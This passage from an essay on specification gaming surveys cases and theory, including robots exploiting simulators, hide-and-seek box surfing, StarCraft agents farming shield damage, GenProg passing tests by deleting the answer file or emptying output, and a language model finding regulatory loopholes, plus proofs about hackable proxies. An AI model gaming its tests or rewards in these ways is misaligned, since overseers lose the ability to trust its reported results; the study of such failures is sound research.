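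Lehman and colleagues treat a similar feat differently. Another team used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table, and then disabled the arm's gripper so that it could not open or close. The search found movements that struck the box in a way that forced the gripper open, after which it held the box firmly. Both robots overcame a physical handicap, but the second team had disabled the gripper on purpose. Lehman and colleagues say the result undermined the experimenters' intent, and they group it with bugs. The same movement would have been a welcome repair if a gripper had jammed by accident in a factory.

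### Whether this makes gaming subjective

One objection to this view is that it makes gaming only a matter of opinion. If the same movement is an exploit in a laboratory and a repair in a factory, a developer could escape any charge of gaming by announcing a different purpose afterwards. The contractors in Texarkana did something like this when they said higher test scores had been the goal.

Defenders of the view can reply that something can depend on what a person wants and still be a fact. Whether a parcel is late depends on the date the sender promised, but anyone who knows that date can check, and a new promise made after delivery does not change the answer. Similarly, Ofria wanted replication rates to stay constant, and even people who did not care about his experiment could check that they rose. People who disagree about the evolved radio can also both be right, provided they say which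 purpose they mean.

Investigation can also overturn a first impression of gaming. Babak Hodjat was testing a system on the multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn to forward the right input signal. The system produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules to be correct. According to Lehman and colleagues, his team suspected an exploit and tested a solution on every possible case, expecting to find a bug in the scoring. The solution was correct every time. It needed fewer rules because it made use of the order in which the system evaluated them. Feldt had been equally suspicious of his nearly perfect aircraft brakes, and he was right. If gaming were only a matter of how a result looks to people, neither test could have shown whether the suspicion was correct.

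The reply is weaker when the intention is vague or becomes clear only afterwards. Lehman and colleagues face a related problem with surprise, which they treat as subjective. They think experimenters can still report it objectively, but warn that hindsight makes results look more predictable than they were. Hindsight can distort intentions too. Experimenters may come to believe that the task always ruled out a result they dislike, or forget, when they like a result, that they had wanted something else. A purpose recorded before the run is therefore better evidence of what they intended than a complaint made after it. But Cully's team could not have recorded whether walking without feet was acceptable, because the possibility had not occurred to them. If the general purpose does not settle such a case either, there is no fact about whether it is gaming until somebody decides what they want.

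## Whether repairing the metric ends the gaming

When a search games a metric, designers usually repair the metric and run the search again. If gaming comes from mistakes in the specification, each repair should remove one of them, and after a few rounds the search should produce what the designer wanted. If gaming is a feature of optimisation, every repair should expose another exploit, because the repaired metric is still imperfect and the search still selects strongly for high scores on it.

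A second exploit after a repair is consistent with both predictions, because the metric might have only two flaws or an endless series of them. A longer series of repairs gives better evidence, especially if later exploits take longer to appear or score lower. A designer does not have to remove every exploit to stop the gaming. A search tends to settle on the first high-scoring solution it reaches, so gaming can stop once the intended solution is easier to reach than the remaining exploits. If the search cannot reach the intended solution, good repairs may leave it without a high-scoring solution.

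### Jumping creatures and carbon atoms

Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures like Sims's, in a different simulator, to jump as high as possible. According to Lehman and colleagues, he first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally also a tall tower that scored well by standing still.

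Krcah then scored creatures by the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A tower's lowest block stays put, so towers now scored nothing. Some of the new creatures improved the score nearly tenfold. They were again extremely tall, with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, toppled head first and swung the foot into the air, so the block that had started lowest ended up very high without a jump.

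Lehman and colleagues do not mention a third metric. One candidate is how far the centre of gravity rises above its starting height, which would give towers and toppling creatures little or no score. But a creature that began folded up could score by standing up, so the metric would have to count only the rise after the creature left the ground. That would more or less define a jump, and the metric may then have no faults left. Faults in the simulator would remain, such as the collision error that threw Sims's creatures into the air.

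Repairing the metric did not end the gaming in William Punch's search for low-energy carbon structures. The physicists he worked with hoped to find a new molecule resembling the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. The search first reached very low energies by putting every atom at the same point, so the physicists changed their energy model to forbid this. The next run reached very low energies by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues suggest that the physicists may have wanted a problem solver rather than an "edge case detector".

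The physicists had tested their model well, but presumably only on arrangements that atoms might actually adopt. The search could try any arrangement, and forbidding one impossible arrangement left the others open. Nobody knows how many more repairs the model needed, because the physicists stopped the project, so it does not show that the search would have kept finding exploits forever.

### Hide-and-seek

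*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a much longer history. The OpenAI team used reinforcement learning to train two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, the hiders gained 1 point if they were all out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

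The first versions of the hide-and-seek game had no boundary, and Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards for ever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The team stopped this by enclosing the play area and imposing a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside it.

The agents then developed the kinds of strategies the team had hoped for. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. The seekers learned to climb in over ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area first. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last development. But after about 380 million games, the seekers learned to surf, climbing onto a box from a locked ramp, gripping the box and riding it to the fort. They could do this because the simulator let agents push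 themselves along even when off the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before building anything.

The surfing appeared more than 200 million games after the locked ramps. Someone who had stopped training in that interval would have concluded that the repaired environment had no serious exploits left. Finding no new exploits after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair was complete, unless the search has run for a long time.

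Baker and colleagues left box surfing in the environment and counted it among the six stages of strategy they observed. The hiders partly countered it by learning to lock the boxes, but their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues do not expect this environment to produce more than six stages, but they list building environments free of such exploits as a problem for future research.

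### StarCraft

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. Its designers rewarded agents for reducing an enemy's hit points or shield points, but enemy units of the Protoss race regenerate their shields. Killing a Protoss unit with *h* hit points and *s* shield points before its shields regenerate earns *h* + *s* in damage rewards. Depleting its shields and letting them recover fully *n* times before killing it earns *h* + (*n* + 1)*s*. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to wait for the shields to recover before attacking again.

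Agents also learned to leave the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in program then took over their units and fought well enough to win. The team changed the boundary so the built-in program could no longer take over.

Dharna and colleagues say the agents broke the simulator after the team had repaired the shield problem. Jakob Foerster's recollection, which they also print, places the simulator exploit in the first experiments, "without reward shaping", meaning without extra rewards for intermediate progress such as damage. If he is right, the two exploits belonged to different versions of the task, and closing the shield exploit did not lead the agents to a new one. The shield exploit may have arrived with the damage reward. Both repairs seem to have held, and researchers have since used the challenge widely as a benchmark.

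Repairs also ended the gaming in several shorter cases. In NERO, a 2005 video game with evolving robots, the robots learned a wiggle that carried them up and over walls. The developers fixed the fault in the game engine, and the robots then walked around the walls. Sims's settling period and Ellefsen's random ordering each worked on the first attempt, while Charles Ofria needed three attempts to stop his digital organisms from replicating faster.

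The successful repairs removed what each exploit depended on, such as the speed gained by falling or the fixed order of the food. By contrast, Krcah's second metric still rewarded height, and the repaired carbon model still gave low energies to impossible structures.

### GenProg and its exploits

Automated program repair gives better numbers, because researchers can count how many repairs pass the tests and then check separately how many are correct. GenProg, first published in 2009, repairs faulty programs by evolution. The user supplies the program and a set of tests, at least one of which it fails.

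In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues explain how GenProg works. It first finds the parts of the program that run during the failing tests. It then makes a population of random patches that delete code there or insert code copied from elsewhere in the program. A patch's fitness is a weighted count of the tests that the patched program passes. GenProg recombines and mutates the better patches until one passes every test or time runs out.

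Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, described some of the results in a talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013). In a trial by MIT Lincoln Laboratory on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared the program's output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg produced a patch that deleted the file and output nothing. Lehman and colleagues add that, with the file gone, other candidates in the population also received perfect scores. A limit on processor time, meant to catch endless loops, led to programs that slept for ever and so used no processor time.

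GenProg also had to repair a web server that attackers could take over through POST requests, which browsers use to send data. None of the five tests of normal behaviour used POST, so GenProg removed support for it. When the team added a POST test, GenProg produced a good repair. Lehman and colleagues say that "in all cases" like these, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to improved programs.

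### Patches that pass and patches that are correct

Two studies in 2015 tested that optimistic view on many bugs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined patches from GenProg and two related tools. GenProg's developers had reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs in large programs. Qi and colleagues ran the patched programs on the original test inputs, checked the outputs against the correct ones, and then judged whether each patch that passed had really fixed the bug.

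| Tool | Search method | Patches examined | Right output on all test inputs | Correct patches | Bugs correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Evolutionary | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | Random | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | Deterministic | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 of 105 |

Nearly three quarters of GenProg's patches failed tests that they had supposedly passed, mainly because of the scoring software. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program reported that it had finished normally, not the image it produced. For the programming language PHP, the scoring software ran the test script with the patched version of PHP. A patch that made PHP crash therefore also crashed the script, and the software recorded the crash as a pass. Weimer had mentioned this exploit in his talk two years earlier.

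Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program or making it stop early. Some removed security checks. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality, and it correctly fixed three bugs, one more than GenProg.

Qi and colleagues also repeated the runs that had produced wrong patches, after repairing the scoring software and adding tests that exposed each wrong patch. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. When they added two more tests to catch these and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches.

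The gaming stopped after two rounds of repairs to the metric, but GenProg still did not fix the bugs. Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. GenProg may be unable to build correct patches for most of these bugs by deleting and copying code. The fitness function also gives the search little guidance, because most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so a patch that gets halfway to a fix usually scores the same as no patch.

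Weimer had said that the quality of a repair is the minimum of the quality of the technique and the quality of the tests. Better tests help only while the tests are the weaker of the two. In the web server case, GenProg could produce a good repair, and adding one test was enough to get it. For most of the 105 bugs, the technique was the limiting factor, but the weak tests had hidden this by rewarding patches that were not good repairs. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective, GenProg's creators (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) value GenProg mainly as an existence proof that a program can generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs.

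### How better tests change the patches

Smith and colleagues studied smaller programs, where correct patches were easier to find, using 998 faulty versions of six short programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor and one generated automatically from a correct solution. GenProg was given tests only from the instructor's set, and it found at least one patch that passed all of them for about 60% of the programs it tried to repair.

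When Smith and colleagues gave GenProg all of the instructor's tests, the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. Patches did worse on the held-out tests when GenProg had only a quarter, a half or three quarters of the instructor's tests. More thorough tests therefore reduced the gaming but did not end it.

The source of the tests also mattered. Patches evolved on the automatically generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches evolved on the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) describes a related attempt that used a different repair method and added generated tests for 224 bugs in Java programs. The extra tests often changed the patch but were not effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones. A generator can easily produce new inputs, but someone still has to know the correct output for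 each.

A modest amount of selection on an incomplete set of tests is evidently enough to cause the problem, with or without evolution. The random search that Smith and colleagues tested also had a median of 75%, and the students' own fixes did better on the instructor's tests than on the unseen ones. Lo and Le Goues report the same weakness in tools that derive patches by logical analysis of the program.

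### A new rule for every loophole

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, made repair part of the training loop. They wrote 72 simulated settings in which someone operates under a set of rules, such as a traveller buying airline tickets. They based 32 of these on real regulations, but removed the amendments that regulators, courts or companies had made to close known loopholes.

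In each round, a language model reads the rules and the scoring scheme and writes several strategies in ordinary prose. A second language model simulates what would happen and assigns points. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring kinds of strategy more likely. Whenever a strategy succeeds by exploiting a loophole, the system adds a new rule against it to the next prompt. Strategies that break any rule earn no points.

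Although nobody told the model to look for loopholes, in ten rounds it found strategies matching 61% of the historical amendments. The untrained model matched 54% when it made the same number of attempts in one go. Liu and colleagues then extended five of the historical settings to 100 rounds.

| Setting | Loopholes found | Rules added | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
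| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the process does not settle down, since the total number of loopholes kept growing through all 100 rounds. This is the longest repair history of any case here, but it seems to be weaker evidence that gaming is inherent than the growing total suggests. The best scores came in the first half of every run, and in three settings within the first dozen or so rounds. By the last round the exploits had become less profitable, and in four settings the pass rate was 0%, which seems to mean that no strategy in that round complied with the accumulated rules. The model may have run out of loopholes in those settings, or it may have been unable to write a plan that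 respected dozens of rules at once.

The kind of repair matters even more. The added rules forbade particular strategies, while the scoring scheme and the simulator stayed the same. In the airline setting, travellers earn a point for every dollar they save. A ticket with a connection is sometimes cheaper than a direct flight to the connecting city, so a traveller can save money by buying the longer journey and getting off at the connection. The scheme still awards points for this, however many rules forbid versions of it. Liu and colleagues observe that many of the generated rules addressed a strategy's wording but left its mechanism intact, and that later strategies often used the same mechanism in more compliant language. People who blame faulty specifications would expect this, because nobody had corrected the fault.

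Legislators often have to repair rules in the same way, since they cannot change what companies want. The drug patent setting is based on a real American example. Makers of brand-name drugs could once delay a cheaper competitor with several successive 30-month stays, until Congress limited them to one in 2003. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that payments to competitors for staying off the market could be challenged under antitrust law. Bills against other delaying tactics were still before Congress in 2026. The loopholes the trained model found led to rules in roughly the same order. Delay remained profitable after every amendment, and companies kept looking for ways to achieve it.

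### Which histories people record

Most of the repair histories come from collections of anecdotes, and the way people collect them distorts the record in several directions. Gaming that continues after a repair makes a better story than gaming that one repair ends. Suppose 100 projects each run into an exploit, and one repair is enough in 90 of them, while the other 10 run into a second exploit. If researchers report a tenth of the simple cases and half of the others, a collection will contain nine simple cases and five with a second exploit. More than a third of its stories will involve a second exploit, although this happened in only a tenth of the projects.

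Survivorship bias works the other way, making repair look more successful than it is. A researcher who eventually gets the experiment to work has a paper to write and a story with a satisfying end, but one who gives up after the fourth exploit may never mention it. The carbon project is unusual because it was recorded despite failing, and many similar failures may have gone unrecorded.

Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. The developers' impression is better evidence than a count of anecdotes because they have also seen many uneventful runs. However, striking failures are easier to remember, which could skew that impression.

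The program repair studies largely avoid these distortions because Qi and colleagues and Smith and colleagues examined whole collections of bugs, chosen without regard to whether GenProg would game them. They also show that people can report only the exploits they notice, a bias that no collection of anecdotes can correct. GenProg's developers noticed and reported the empty list and the deleted file, but the published results counted 304 patches that failed their own tests as successes until someone else compared the outputs.

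## Whether a metric can exist that cannot be gamed

Krcah's second jumping score and GenProg's extra tests each replaced one imperfect metric with another. Researchers have also tried to determine by proof whether any metric other than the goal itself can be safe from gaming. Their answers depend heavily on which candidates a search can produce and on how they define "safe".

### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. It concerns policies, which are rules for what an agent does in each state it can reach. Let *J*(*π*) be the average total reward that policy *π* collects. A true reward and a proxy are *hackable* if there are two policies *π* and *π*′ such that

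*J*_proxy(*π*) > *J*_proxy(*π*′) and *J*_true(*π*) < *J*_true(*π*′)

Switching from *π*′ to *π* then raises the proxy and lowers the true value. One such pair makes the proxy hackable. Sims's speed score, for example, ranked a toppling twenty-metre tower above any crawler slower than one metre per second. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no change that raises it can lower the true value, however the search finds that change.

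Two kinds of unhackable proxy are easy to find but useless. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same value, and an equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other kind exists.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between three actions, A, B and C.

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 1 |
| Always B | 1 | 0 |
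| Always C | 0 | 0 |
| A with probability 0.25, otherwise C | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The proxy is unhackable if only the first three policies are available. It does not distinguish B from C, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Adding the fourth policy, which chooses at random, makes the proxy hackable, because the proxy ranks the random policy above B even though that policy is worth only half as much.

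Giving B a higher proxy value helps only if the new value is exactly 0.5, because B's true value equals that of a coin toss between A and C. If the proxy gives B 0.4, a policy that chooses A 45% of the time and C otherwise scores higher on the proxy, at 0.45, but its true value is 0.9, compared with 1 for B. If the proxy gives B 0.6, it ranks B above some mixtures of A and C that have a higher true value. At 0.5, the proxy is half the true value for every option, so the two rank all policies the same way.

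Skalse and colleagues proved this for every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that chooses actions with set probabilities, every unhackable pair of rewards is either equivalent or includes a trivial reward. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Plotted by these frequencies, the policies fill a solid region. If two such sums never rank two policies in that region in opposite orders, they must rank all of them the same way, unless one sum is constant. The result still holds if the agent is limited to nearly optimal policies, or to nearly deterministic ones, because those sets also contain a solid region.

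The theorem rules out a guarantee against gaming but does not imply that gaming will happen. In the example, a search that maximises the proxy ends at A, which is also the best policy by the true objective. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict because it also counts policies with a high true value and a low proxy value, which a search is unlikely to find. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which will probably not solve climate change along the way.

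### Finite sets of genomes

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for finite sets of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on a line.

Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms (an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen), each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. One that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values the latter more.

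An evolutionary algorithm with fixed-length genomes searches a finite set. Genomes of 20 bits, for example, allow about a million candidates. If each encodes one policy, the theorem normally guarantees a safe proxy, but a designer may need to know almost the whole true ranking to write it down. This is because the proof starts from the true reward and alters it gradually until two policies of different value are tied, so the resulting proxy may differ from the true ranking only in a few ties. Genomes made of hundreds of network weights also form a finite set, but only because computers store numbers with limited precision. Their policies can be so close together that misranked pairs, like the 45% mixture and B, are easy to produce.

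However, the impossibility theorem assumes that a policy's value adds up rewards from individual steps, whereas a fitness function in evolution can be any rule. It could give 1 to every candidate whose true value reaches some standard and 0 to the rest. If the standard is a true value of 1 in the example, A and B pass, while C and the mixture in the table fail. Such a rule never ranks a worse candidate above a better one, even among infinitely many candidates. But the designer has to be able to tell whether a candidate's true value reaches the standard.

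Even a perfect metric can rank candidates wrongly in a faulty simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a matching impossibility result for simulators, and here even a finite set of policies brings no general guarantee. The paper also bounds these ranking errors. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, about *H* steps matter, and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are never wrong by more than *δ*. If simulation and reality then rank two policies in opposite orders, the margin between the policies is at most *H*²*δ* in at least one of the two. If *δ* is 0.0001, the limit is 0.01 for 10 steps and 1 for 100. The bound requires the simulator to be accurate everywhere, and Sims's was badly wrong for fast twitching.

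### Attributes the proxy leaves out

Maier and colleagues' argument for the strong form of Goodhart's law depends on the assumption that achieving a high score uses up something the goal requires. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built this assumption into a model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world, a machine optimises a proxy that includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among all the attributes.

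Suppose a website divides 20 units of effort between engagement, *x*, and its users' well-being, *y*. Its owner values √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The proxy measures only engagement.

| Engagement (the proxy) | Well-being | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (start) | 18 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 18 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 20 (end) | 0 | 4.5 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the site had neglected engagement. After the halfway point it does harm, and the final outcome is worse than the starting point.

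The loss in this example is limited because well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that without such a limit, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Their main condition is, roughly, that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, fully optimising an incomplete proxy with any algorithm reduces value below any given level if a neglected attribute can fall far enough. They also simulated a recommendation system with four valued attributes, and every proxy made from two of them eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

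The result depends on real competition between the attributes, and there was little between length and sharpness in the lens searches.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to keep the neglected attributes fixed, but in the website example this would prevent any improvement, since the site has no spare effort. The other is to update the proxy during optimisation so that it always rewards what matters most at that point. At the start, one more unit of effort is worth about 0.35 on engagement and 0.12 on well-being, so the owner rewards engagement. At 10 units each, another unit is worth the same on either, and the owner stops the machine there, at the best possible division. With more attributes this method can stop short of the best state, but they show that combining the two remedies reaches it.

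The guarantees for updating assume that the owner knows these relative values and that the machine wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for the owner to react, and does not interfere with the updates. If the machine might destroy well-being for a negligible gain in engagement, the owner gets the best guarantee by switching it off immediately.

### How much a safe objective must contain

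Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They accept that a designer can usually patch any particular failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. Their theorem says that a safe objective must contain at least

*D* / *p*

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here *p* is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* measures how far an acceptable result is from what the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary objective.

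Suppose the acceptable value is 0.5, an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, and *p* is one in a million. Then *D* is 2.3 bits and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes for an agent that maintains a company's software, because describing one outcome might take terabytes. But *D* depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and it reaches a terabyte only if fewer than one outcome in 2 to the power of several trillion is safe. Unless safe outcomes are that rare, describing an outcome completely takes much more information than picking out a safe one.

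The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value, and argue that the amount of information needed can remain just as large. But a person who dislikes one blackout presumably dislikes most others, so the amount depends greatly on how far preferences generalise.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can provide, some proxy within that limit improves on the starting point if the agent optimises it weakly enough.

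### When to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop optimising from the geometry of policies. It treats each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction for the search to move in. The angle between two rewards measures how much they differ.

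A walk across a field illustrates the argument. The proxy measures progress north, while the true goal is progress in a direction 30 degrees west of north. Each metre north therefore adds 1 to the proxy and cos 30° = 0.87 to the true value. The walker then meets a fence and can get further north only by following it 70 degrees east of north. Each metre along the fence still raises the proxy by 0.34, but it lowers the true value by 0.17 because the fence runs 100 degrees away from the true goal.

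The designer does not know the true direction, but may know that it is within some angle *θ* of the proxy. A path at an angle *φ* to the proxy could then be as much as *φ* + *θ* from the true goal, and progress turns into loss beyond 90 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop the search as soon as

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin *θ* × the greatest possible gain per unit

For 30 degrees, this means stopping when the gain falls below half its greatest rate, so the walker stops at the fence.

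They tested the rule in small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. Almost every pair of rewards was hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, so hackability is a poor guide to whether optimisation will do harm. Because the rewards were random, the 19.3% does not estimate how often real designers' proxies fail.

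The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it has to guard against the worst case. If the fence had run 70 degrees west of north, following it would have gained 0.77 per metre on the true goal, but the rule would still have stopped the walker.

Unlike Maier and colleagues, Karwowski's team offers a way to find a stopping point in advance. The method needs a reliable upper limit on the angle *θ*, and its guarantee fails if the true angle exceeds that limit. The team suggests estimating the angle with a more expensive evaluator, such as expert judgement.

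### Hiding the test

Some designers try to remove the incentive to game a metric by keeping part of it secret. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, describes a developer who trains a language model and an evaluator who tests it. The evaluator wants the model to do well on all tasks that matter to society but has tests for only some of them. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tests, the developer trains for those, and no such set can guarantee the best result for society.

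The evaluator can instead keep the tests private and draw one at random. The developer then does best by training for each task in proportion to how likely it believes that task is to be tested. If these beliefs match the tasks' real importance, the developer trains exactly the model society wants. The developer may also prepare for tasks the evaluator has never thought of, because it wrongly believes they could be on the test.

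A single random task gives a noisy score, but using more tasks reveals more about the test. Truong and colleagues consider a developer whose beliefs are correct at first but shift towards the evaluator's choice of tasks. After *m* observed tests out of *N* possible tasks, the loss to society is at most 4*Bm*/(*m* + *N*), where *B* is the largest difference between two models' scores on any task. With 1,000 tasks and 10 tests per round, this bound is 0.36*B* after 10 rounds. After about 33 rounds the bound exceeds *B*, the largest possible loss, and no longer limits the loss. They therefore recommend that evaluators keep adding new kinds of task.

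The scheme works on people who anticipate a test, which an evolutionary algorithm cannot do. A task that is not in the evaluator cannot affect which genomes survive. Random tests can still remove a pattern that candidates would otherwise exploit, as shuffling the food did for Ellefsen, but Ofria's organisms adapted even to random inputs.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Designers often add rewards for partial progress because a distant goal gives a search too little guidance. The StarCraft agents gamed such a reward by waiting for enemy shields to recover. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to collect the reward repeatedly by riding in circles.

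Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of partial credit that avoids this. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. Moving from *s* to *s*′ then earns an extra reward of

*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *γ* is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

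Suppose the potential is minus the cyclist's distance from the goal in metres, and *γ* is 0.99. Riding from 20 metres away to 10 earns 0.99 × (−10) + 20 = 10.1. Riding back earns 0.99 × (−20) + 10 = −9.8. With the second step discounted, the lap earns about 0.4, and an endless series of laps earns 20 in total. Riding straight to the goal also earns 20, in two steps worth 10.1 and, after discounting, 9.9. Circling therefore earns no more from the potential than riding to the goal does, and it misses the reward for arriving.

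The cancellation is general. Over *T* steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[*γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + *γ*[*γ*Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = *γ*ᵀΦ(*s*ᴛ) − Φ(*s*₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. As *T* grows, discounting shrinks the last term to zero, which leaves −Φ(*s*₀), a constant that depends only on the starting state. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the potential must be bounded and that tasks with an end need an extra condition, usually a potential of zero in every final state. He also restates the converse theorem that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of extra reward based on moves between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policies.

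A similar scheme would probably have stopped the StarCraft exploit. If the potential were the negative of the enemy's remaining hit points and shield points, the agents would lose the reward they had gained by damaging a shield when it recovered.

This form of partial credit does not contradict the impossibility theorem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so the new reward is equivalent to the old one. The partial credit therefore adds no new way to game the metric, but it leaves any existing fault in place. It also does not help an evolutionary algorithm that scores candidates by their total reward from a common start, because adding the same constant to every score does not change which candidates survive.

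### Exact checkers

A test that passes a result only if its true value is high enough cannot be gamed, and in mathematics a computer can sometimes apply such a test. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms the proof uses, unless the kernel has a bug. Anyone can list those axioms to make sure that none of them assumes what was to be proved. Passing the check is therefore almost the same as proving the stated theorem, however strange the search that produced the proof.

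The remaining risk is that the statement differs from what its author meant. GenProg's "repaired" sorting program returns an empty list, which counts as sorted, so Lean would accept a proof that its output is always in order. The author also has to state that the output contains the same items as the input. A proof of both statements covers every possible input, which no finite set of tests can do, but it doesn't show how fast the program runs.

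Some errors in statements are harder to see. Lean defines division by zero as zero so that every expression has a value. In ordinary arithmetic no number *x* satisfies 5/*x* = 0, but in Lean *x* = 0 does. If a statement doesn't exclude such a case, it may have an easy proof that doesn't solve the intended problem. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. A strong search is likely to find these shortcuts because they are easier than the intended proof. But a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so people can inspect it closely before the search begins.

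An exact checker that only accepts or rejects finished proofs gives a search no credit for getting close, which was also a problem for GenProg. A designer might reward each intermediate goal the search proves, but the search could then split a problem into ten trivial goals and collect ten rewards. With a potential based on the number of goals still open, the search would lose about as much reward by creating those goals as it gained by proving them. This could guide a reinforcement learner safely. An evolutionary algorithm, however, would have to give credit for unfinished proofs, and a proof with only one goal left open may have all its difficulty in that goal.

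## Whether rewarding novelty or interest avoids gaming

An exact checker can establish that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving. Open-ended systems constantly face the same problem. They have no fixed goal, but their memory and computing time are limited, so they need some way to choose which results to keep and build on. Designers have tried rewarding novelty, the gap between two agents' scores, the diversity of an archive and, more recently, a language model's rating of how interesting a result is. These are all specified objectives too, and a search can game them.

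### The agent that watched flowers

Peter Whidden used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play Pokémon Red, a video game in which the player crosses a large world, collecting creatures and winning badges. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it wins a badge, so Whidden also rewarded it for exploring. The program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen. When a new screen didn't closely match any of them, the agent earned a reward and the program stored that screen too.

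Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that this quickly got the agent out of its starting room and into the first town. The agent then stayed in one area with animated water and flowers and people walking about, because their movements kept producing screens that were not in the store. If the water and the flowers have four frames each and three people can each stand on any of 20 squares, the agent can collect 4 × 4 × 20³ = 128,000 different screens without moving.

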